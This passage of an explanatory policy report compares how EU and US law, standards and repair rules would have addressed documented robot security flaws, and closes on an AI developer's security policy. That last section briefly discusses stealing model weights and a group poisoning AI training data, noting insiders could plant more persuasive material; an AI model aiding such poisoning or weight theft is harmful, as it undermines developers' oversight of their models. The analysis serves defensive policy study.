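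The laws are weakest in the 11 days before the attack, when the company knew about the flaw but neither law required it to warn the hotels. Extending the reporting duty to every serious flaw would close this gap, but it would also create a much longer list of unfixed flaws that someone could steal. A private warning telling owners to turn off Bluetooth would reveal less than a technical report, and the company would be wise to send one even without a legal duty.

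### Which documented cases the EU laws would have changed

The table assumes that both laws had fully applied at the time, and that the company sold the product in the EU and tried to comply.

| Case | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| UniBLEed | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented |
| Shark vacuums | No effect | Probably shortened |
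| DJI Romo | No effect | Little effect |
| Ecovacs vacuums | No effect | Perhaps shortened |
| Amazon Q | No effect | Owners told sooner |

Even a brief security review should catch a mistake like giving every robot the same key. It is less clear whether such a review should have caught UniBLEed, because it combined several smaller faults and took a skilled researcher about three months to find.

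SharkNinja took 131 days from tokay0's report to its fix. The Act requires fixes "without delay" but sets no number of days. Even so, taking four months to change permissions that the company controlled on its own servers would be hard to defend. DJI says it fixed its fault within about two weeks of finding it, so a legal duty would have saved little time. The Act probably would not have prevented the DJI fault. The Romo had the fault despite three security certifications, and under the Act the makers of most ordinary products will assess their own compliance.

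Whether Ecovacs had a flaw to fix depends on how the strangers got in. If they used stolen passwords, the vacuum may have had none. But the attacks took place over at least five days, and a prompt warning to owners might have spared the family in El Paso. The outsider's change to Amazon Q looks like a severe incident under the Act. Amazon would have had to give an early warning within a day, and would have found it harder to tell customers at first only that someone had "attempted" a change.

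Neither law would have helped much against people who used cones, eggs or sledgehammers, because they did not exploit a software flaw. The ordinary offences of obstruction and damage apply in those cases.

### American law on intruders and recalls

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately by sending it code or commands. "Damage" includes making a system unavailable, so the activists in the hypothetical mass stop would be guilty even if every robot worked normally afterwards. Harming ten or more computers within a year, as any attack on a fleet would, can bring up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 20 years if the intruder recklessly causes serious injury.

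The law is less clear about people who use a genuine login to reach more than it should allow, as Azdoufal did with his DJI token. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. It did not decide whether a technical barrier must mark those parts or a rule in the terms of service is enough. That question matters for Azdoufal's conduct because DJI's servers had no barrier between one customer's robots and another's.

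Hacking laws only punish offenders, and they have not yet done so in the main cases here. Nobody is known to have identified the people who shouted through the Ecovacs vacuums, or charged the outsider who altered Amazon Q. The prospect of prison may deter some activists, but probably less if they expect to stay anonymous.

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, but federal regulators mostly rely on recalls, which can work well for a security flaw. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, days after a story appeared about two researchers taking remote control of a Jeep on a motorway with a journalist at the wheel. Owners could already download a fix and install it from a USB stick, but with the recall the company mailed the update to them.

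A similar recall for robots would depend on where they work. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a home robot that might injure someone, but it can do little about a robot vacuum with a flaw that exposes its camera to outsiders. A humanoid in a warehouse is not normally a consumer product, so it usually falls outside the commission's authority. Workplace regulators can act against the employer, but they have no comparable power to make the manufacturer recall every robot of that model.

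### Limits on foreign-made robots

Several American rules are based on where a robot comes from rather than how secure it is. Besides the ban on foreign-made robot vacuums, the government has restricted federal purchases of Chinese drones since late 2023. Lawmakers have proposed similar limits for ground robots, including humanoids. A January 2025 rule bars the sale of connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with the 2027 model year, which would keep out robotaxis such as Baidu's. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened a national-security investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery, which could lead to tariffs.

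The best argument for such limits is that a government could order a maker to send its robots a harmful update. Testing the robot beforehand wouldn't detect an update that didn't exist yet. No security requirement on the product can fully prevent this, because the maker controls the servers and signs the software.

However, banning robots by country of origin is a poor remedy for the known flaws. A ban on Chinese robots would have kept UniPwn and the DJI fault out of American buildings, but it would not have addressed the flaws in American companies' products, such as Shark vacuums and the Vision 60. The EU's rules apply equally to all makers. Heute reports that Chinese mowers are not banned, though importers now have more to check.

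### The industrial-robot standard

Factories also follow ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects physical safety. The standard is voluntary, although customers and insurers often insist on it.

The standard might have prevented the flaw in Universal Robots' software, because a maker that considered who might connect to the arm, and what the arm could then do to a worker, would have had good reason to require a login. But a new edition doesn't change the arms already installed in factories, and it doesn't cover robots in homes or on pavements. A separate standard for industrial robots that must balance, such as humanoids, was still in preparation in 2025.

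### Locks, repairs and research

One of the most effective protections against tampering is to have the robot run only software that its maker has signed. The robot checks the signature each time it starts and won't run a program that an intruder has altered. With this check in place, an attacker who got in through UniPwn might still have controlled the robot for a while, but would have found it much harder to install software that survived a restart.

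The lock restricts the owner too. A hotel can't turn off its robots' Bluetooth if the maker provides no such setting, and if the maker goes bankrupt, nobody can sign fixes for flaws found later. Locks also hinder researchers. A stronger lock might have kept tokay0 from extracting his vacuum's certificate, but the bad permissions would have stayed on Shark's server for the next person who got past the lock.

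Makers can reply that a robot can hurt people other than its owner. Someone who removes the force limit from a humanoid to make it work faster endangers colleagues who had no say in it, and whoever buys the robot second-hand may not know the limit is gone. A thief or an abusive ex-partner who spends ten minutes alone with the machine can also use any access that makers leave open for owners.

A reasonable compromise is to let owners unlock the main computer but not the separate controller that limits speed and force. Unlocking could require opening the case, erase stored video, and disconnect the robot from the maker's cloud so that an altered robot can't reach the rest of the fleet. This would fit the Machinery Regulation fairly well. The regulation requires a record of legitimate interventions, which implies that some interventions are allowed. A business takes on the maker's duties if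 it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that creates a new hazard and calls for new protective measures.

American copyright law also forbids people to break digital locks, even on products they own. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and those from October 2024 cover good-faith security research and the repair of devices designed mainly for consumers. A robot vacuum should qualify for the repair exemption, but a warehouse humanoid probably doesn't. The exemptions don't allow anyone to sell or share tools for breaking the locks, so each owner largely has to work out how to do it alone.

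Researchers also have some protection from hacking laws. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith research designed to avoid harm. The policy covers only federal prosecutions and doesn't stop a company from suing. The EU largely leaves the question to its member states. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who report their findings promptly and do no more than necessary.

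These exemptions clearly cover a researcher who tests her own two vacuums. It is less certain that they cover someone who catalogues thousands of strangers' devices, as Azdoufal did in front of a reporter, even though his demonstration showed the scale of DJI's fault better than a test on one robot would have. A researcher can usually demonstrate a fault on a friend's robot, estimate how many others it affects, and let the maker determine the exact number.

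### Activists in an AI developer's security policy

AI developers also have to decide which attackers to prepare for. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, listed "hacktivists" among the groups that its stricter security standard was meant to stop, along with criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. The list left out the most capable state attackers. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its present commitments may differ.

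That standard addressed theft of a model's weights (its parameters). Theft might appeal to an activist who wanted to free a model, but most activists in the documented cases wanted to stop AI, and a stolen copy would do little to help them. The same precautions give some protection against sabotage, because limiting who can copy the weights usually also limits who can change them.

They would not have affected Poison Fountain, which needs no access to a company's systems. The group claims that its members work for major AI companies, which would be a bigger worry if true. An employee who prepares training data could plant far more persuasive material than a stranger could, and might never need access to the weights.
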